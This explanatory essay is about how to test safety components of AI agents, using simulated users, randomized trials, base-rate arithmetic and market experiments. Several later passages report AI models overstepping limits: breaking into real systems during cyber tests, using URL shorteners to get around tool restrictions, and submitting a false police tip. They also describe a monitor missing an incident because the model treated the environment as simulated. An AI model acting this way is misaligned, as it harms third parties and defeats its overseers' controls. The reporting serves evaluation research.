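Simulated users match people less well when the differences are small. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 past marketing experiments in which a large online shop had randomly shown customers one of two versions of a design. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of cases. Always guessing that the new version was better would have been right in 57%, and repeating the real experiment would have given the same direction in only about 69%, because most of the effects were small. With only 67 experiments, the confidence interval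 for the 70% is about 58% to 82%, so the simulation may have done hardly any better than always guessing the new version. It also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. Adjusting it to customers' earlier behavior reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the experiments, but smaller predictions can be closer to small effects without being any better at identifying which version does better.

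Individual successes are therefore weak evidence. In *AgentA/B* (2025), a test with 1,000 simulated shoppers agreed in direction with a parallel experiment on two million people, but that would happen half the time by chance. Tests with simulated users can often distinguish systems that differ a lot, but testers shouldn't rely on them to detect an effect of a few points.

### Crossing two protocols with two kinds of user

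The direct test is a factorial experiment in which simulated users and people each try the agent with and without the component. The table shows invented results for the confirmation rule, measured in successful frauds per 100 attacked tasks.

| Users | Without the rule | With the rule | Frauds prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated employees | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Real employees | 24 | 18 | 6 |

The simulator underestimates fraud by 4 cases per 100 tasks without the rule and by 14 with it, so it overstates the rule's benefit by 10. A company that compared simulated and real employees only without the rule would have wrongly concluded that the simulator was accurate enough.

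The tester could run the experiment as follows:

1. Use the same tasks, agent model, tools and starting data in all four conditions, and include legitimate tasks as well as attacks.
2. Randomly assign each person some tasks with the rule and others with it switched off. Nobody should do the same task twice, since they would remember the fraud.
3. Run at least two user models, many times each, with the same instructions that people receive.
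4. Calculate the rule's effect with people and with each user model, then the difference between those effects, with a confidence interval that accounts for shared tasks and participants.
5. Accept the simulator for this rule and these tasks only if the interval lies within an equivalence margin.

With enough simulated runs, nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate of the simulator's error comes from the human sample. For the rates in the table, about 127 independent attacked conversations with people per version would measure that error to within 10 percentage points either way. The total of 254 is about half as many as Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected. Measuring the error to within 5 points would take about four times as many conversations. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes each, or about £5,500 in total, so a company that relies heavily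 on simulation can probably afford an occasional check of this kind.

One experiment checks the simulator for only one rule. To learn whether the simulator predicts the effects of changes in general, a tester would have to repeat the comparison for many changes. *SimGym* (2026) does this for redesigns of 50 online shops. It counts how often simulated and real shoppers change their behavior in the same direction and calculates the correlation between the sizes of the changes.

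The people in such an experiment should resemble the real users as closely as possible. In both τ-bench studies, participants played a customer with an invented problem and had no money at stake. The company could have its own employees place their usual kinds of orders, with test accounts in place of real payments.

### Rival firms and other agents

All of these studies simulate people who want the agent to help them, whereas a seller negotiating against the purchasing agent wants a higher price and a fraudster wants to deceive it. The studies provide almost no evidence on whether a language model can play either role realistically. If simulated fraudsters are as polite and cooperative as simulated customers, they may give up too easily and make a weak defense look strong. This is a guess, and a model told to attack might instead be more persistent than most real criminals.

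The simulated sellers in the hotel and marketplace experiments need a separate comparison. If they represent a rival firm, they should be compared with experienced negotiators who earn more when they get a better deal. If the other side is an AI agent, a comparison with people isn't relevant. The tester should use the actual agent where possible, because another firm's agent may run on the same model as the simulation but have different instructions, tools and limits on what it may accept.

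## From a simulated result to a real deployment

Suppose the purchasing company's reviewer prevented 15 frauds per 100 attacked tasks in simulation. The company can expect a similar result on real orders only if six features of the test match real use. Comparing simulated users with people checks only some of these features.

| What has to match | How the test might differ from real use | Data that would check it |
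|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The test contains mostly toner orders, but employees also buy software and repairs | A random sample of real orders, sorted by type |
| Model and tool versions | The provider updates the purchasing model after the test | A log of versions, and a partial rerun of the test after each update |
| Attack rate | Half of the test tasks contain an attack | Investigation of held payments and of a random sample of those that passed |
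| Stakes | No real money leaves the company | Small real payments, and a search of the agent's reasoning for remarks that it is in a test |
| The counterparty's goals | Simulated sellers follow a prompt, while real ones want to earn money | Records of real negotiations and attempted frauds |
| The counterparty's ability to learn the rule | Each simulated seller starts with no memory | Attack success week by week after launch, and repeated attempts by the same seller |

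A better model may not be a safe substitute for the one tested. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers summarize more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but consistency and robustness improved only slightly. Agents often coped with failed tool calls but had trouble with reworded requests. A rerun after a model update should therefore include reworded requests and rearranged data as well as the original tasks.

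Real stakes are hard to reproduce in a simulation because an agent may behave differently when it thinks it is in one. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. When Anthropic rebuilt one incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

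### One attack in a thousand requests

Suppose a gate catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5% of legitimate requests. The table shows the results for 100,000 requests when only the attack rate changes.

| | Half are attacks | One in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50,000 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Attacks caught | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 2,500 | 4,995 |
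| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 1.9% |

Write a for the attack rate, t for the share of attacks caught and f for the false alarm rate. Then:

share of alarms that are correct = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

For half of the alarms to be correct at an attack rate of one in 1,000, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%, a reduction of more than 50-fold. With f still at 5%, catching every attack instead of 95% of them would raise the share of correct alarms only from 1.87% to 1.96%.

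The gate may still be worth having. An alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 1.9%, which could justify a quick look by a person but not an automatic refusal. But that person would see about 53 false alarms for every real attack and might start approving payments without reading them. A simulation in which half of the alarms are real can't show whether this happens.

The attack rate is hard to estimate from the number of alarms. In the example, the gate flags 5.09% of requests. If its false alarm rate were 5.09% instead of 5%, the gate would flag the same share with no attacks. The company can investigate the alarms and count the confirmed attacks, but it also has to know how many attacks the gate misses. Only 5 of the 94,910 requests that pass are attacks, so staff would have to check about 57,000 of them at random to find three. Planting harmless test attacks among the real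 requests takes less work and also gives an estimate of the catch rate, but it covers only the attacks that the testers thought of.

### Reweighting by type of task

If the test contains the right types of task in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct the average. The invented figures below divide the 15 prevented frauds by type.

| Type of fraud | Tasks in the test | Frauds prevented | Prevented per 100 | Share of real attempts |
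|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank account | 50 | 12 | 24 | 10% |
| Hidden fees | 30 | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Invoice for goods never sent | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

Multiplying each effect by its real share and adding the results gives:

0.10 × 24 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.60 × 0 = 5.4 frauds prevented per 100 attempts

The reviewer is therefore about a third as useful as the raw average suggests. The new estimate is also less certain, because 60% of the weight rests on 20 tasks. If type k has a real share of wₖ and nₖ test tasks, and results vary about equally within each type, the test gives about as much information as 1/Σ(wₖ²/nₖ) tasks drawn in the real proportions. Here that is 47 tasks instead of 100. The shares may also be wrong, because the company knows only about the frauds somebody discovered.

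Now suppose 20% of real attempts come from criminals who have taken over a trusted supplier's email account, and the test had no such attacker. The tested types contribute 0.8 × 5.4, or 4.3 prevented frauds per 100 attempts. The reviewer might stop none of the others or all of them, so the total could be anywhere from 4.3 to 24.3. More runs of the old tasks wouldn't narrow that range, and neither would reweighting the results, because none of them involve this attacker. A seller who learns the reviewer's habits over several months is also a new type, even if the frauds look familiar.

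Anthropic's incidents are a real example of a type of situation missing from the tests. Anthropic had no warning of such severe behavior from its audits before release. It says those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Reweighting the existing tests could not have filled that gap.

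### Recording verdicts without enforcing them

The weakest field design, often called shadow mode, is also the safest to start with. The company runs the reviewer on every real payment and records its score, but handles the payment as before, so no purchase is lost. This shows how often the reviewer would flag real orders. If staff investigate a sample, the company can also estimate the false alarm rate.

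A trial that records a gate's verdicts without enforcing them can't show how anyone would react to being blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. An agent has no reason to look for such a workaround until a limit stops it, so a trial without enforcement would probably have missed this. The problem is smaller if a block also ends the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a testing environment.

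A tester can also replay old records through a gate, as Anthropic did with three of its four incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them, and another model's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the most serious incident because it classified the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning. The replay identified a specific weakness that a developer can work on, but three incidents chosen because they went wrong can't establish how often each gate works, and they provide no information about false alarms.

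### Staged release and random assignment

In a staged release, the company enforces the reviewer in one department first, then in others. It can now see how employees, sellers and the agent respond, and it can stop early if the reviewer blocks too much. Measuring the reviewer's effect is harder. If fraud falls after the launch, a new purchasing model or a quiet season may explain it. Departments that volunteer first may also be more careful than the rest. The company can avoid this bias by choosing the order of departments at random. Comparing departments with and without the reviewer in the same week controls for seasonal changes.

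Randomly assigning the gate gives the strongest evidence. For each order, the software decides at random whether to enforce the reviewer. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody recorded. The company should compare all orders as the software assigned them, even those where the reviewer timed out, because removing these would undo the randomization. If employees learn from one held payment to write clearer requests, the company should randomize employees instead of orders, and count employees as the independent units.

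The trial can measure lost purchases quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 82% in completed legitimate orders, the company needs about 290 orders in each group. Detecting a change in fraud takes far longer. If one order in 1,000 contains an attack, and attacks succeed 20% of the time without the reviewer and 5% with it, the company needs about 87,000 orders in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference. It therefore makes sense to measure a gate's effect on legitimate purchases with real traffic and most of its benefit with planted attacks.

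### Rare harms and switching protection off

In that larger trial, about 17 frauds would succeed in the group without the reviewer and 4 in the group with it. A company may accept the 13 extra losses to get better evidence if the money is its own, but it has no right to impose them on customers or strangers who never agreed to take part.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. Without matching runs that had the safeguards on,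 we can't tell how many of these actions the safeguards would have prevented.

A company can often learn what it needs without leaving anyone unprotected. It can randomize payments between two thresholds, or between the old reviewer and a new one. It can also keep a second check in both groups, such as a person who approves every payment, and count the frauds that reach that person. Or it can randomize only payments below 50 dollars, with a rule for stopping the trial early, but the result may not hold for large payments.

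Some harms are too rare to show up in any of these trials, so the company has to search its records for them. The result depends heavily on how it searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as severe. Because the transcripts come largely from testing and training, four in 481 million doesn't show how often customers would meet such behavior. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* recommends reporting how severe failures were as well as how often they occurred, because an average can hide one disastrous case.

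### Agents that share a market

A randomized trial normally assumes that protecting one participant doesn't affect another, but in a market it can. Suppose 100 companies buy in the same marketplace, and fraudsters cheat 20 of them every month. The marketplace gives a perfect filter to a random half of the companies, and the fraudsters turn to the other half.

| | Companies cheated with the filter | Companies cheated without it | Total |
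|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the filter | – | 20 of 100 | 20 |
| Half have the filter | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 |
| Everyone has the filter | 0 of 100 | – | 0 |

The trial compares 0% with 40%, so the filter appears to lower fraud by 40 percentage points. Giving it to everyone would lower fraud by only 20 points, from 20% to zero, and during the trial it prevented no fraud. If the filter instead drives fraudsters out of the marketplace, the unprotected companies benefit too, and the trial understates the effect.

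The remedy is to randomize whole markets, or whole periods within one market, so that everyone who trades together does so under the same rule. Markets that share sellers don't count as separate. If the tester randomizes periods, they should leave out the first days after each switch, when frauds that began under the old rule are still running.

Assigning the filter to whole markets or periods greatly reduces statistical power, because the markets or periods are now the independent units. With six markets, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the filter. Even if all three do better than the other three, a two-sided test that compares the result with every possible choice can't give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. With eight markets, four of which get the filter, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03, however many trades each market contains.

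### Agents trading real belongings

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then negotiated without further human involvement. Four copies of the market ran in parallel. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two copies, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead.

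In one of the all-Opus markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods. The evidence on the two models comes mainly from the mixed markets, where nobody carried out the deals. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had completed the survey.

People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku (p = 0.001). Across all four markets, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. These effects are large compared with the median price of 12 dollars. But by these estimates, a deal between two Opus agents would cost only about 23 cents more than one between two Haiku agents, so the price advantage a person gains by upgrading alone would largely disappear if everyone upgraded.

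The trial also recorded the opinions of people who had to live with their deals, which a simulation can't supply. Average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage is somewhat too strong, because the confidence interval for the share who preferred Opus is 42% to 76%. Still, a company that waited for complaints could easily overlook a component that costs its users money.

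Real owners also have histories that a list of invented values leaves out. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Project Deal can't show whether any safety component works, because it varied the whole model and not individual checks. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't make the market adversarial, so the results reveal little about how agents would cope with fraud.

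### Fixed prompts and human testers

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes NIST's pilot of the ARIA program, which compared fixed prompts with human use. Five organizations submitted seven applications built to discuss TV series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with people who tried to break their guardrails, and with people who used them normally.

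NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The table shows scores averaged over the five questions that annotators answered in all three kinds of test.

| Application | Fixed prompts | People trying to break it | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| TV guide | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

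Fixed prompts made the trip planner look safer than it was in normal use and the meal planner look much riskier, so a tester couldn't correct the fixed-prompt scores by adding the same amount to each. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only three to eight fixed prompts per purpose and the published scores have no confidence intervals. Some of the meal prompts were also unusually awkward, such as one asking for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

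Field results also depend on people's judgment of what happened. In the first round of annotation, annotators asked whether an application had violated a guardrail answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741. A trial that randomizes a gate will have the same difficulty if its outcome is a judgment about a conversation rather than an event such as a payment to the wrong account.

The normal use was also somewhat artificial. NIST asked people to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, and its plan uses the phrase "pseudo-real world conditions". The pilot tested each application as a whole. No one used the same application with the guardrail removed, so the pilot can't separate the guardrail's effect from the model's.

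### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions lists things its models did on real websites during tests and internal use. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

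A form submitted on a simulated web page reaches nobody, and the simulation contains only pages that testers thought to include. Random selection from the real web produced a page on a police site that few testers would have chosen. The impact was small partly because the police site had its own spam check, so the small impact is not evidence that Anthropic's checks would have contained the harm.

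The incident can't show how often Claude submits such forms, because that requires knowing how many similar pages it stopped on. It also can't show whether a particular gate would have helped. To find out, a tester could build copies of tip lines, benefit claims and other sensitive forms, and run the agent on them with and without the gate. The tester could then let the agent browse real pages with submission disabled in the software, and record which forms it tries to send and the gate's decision on each.
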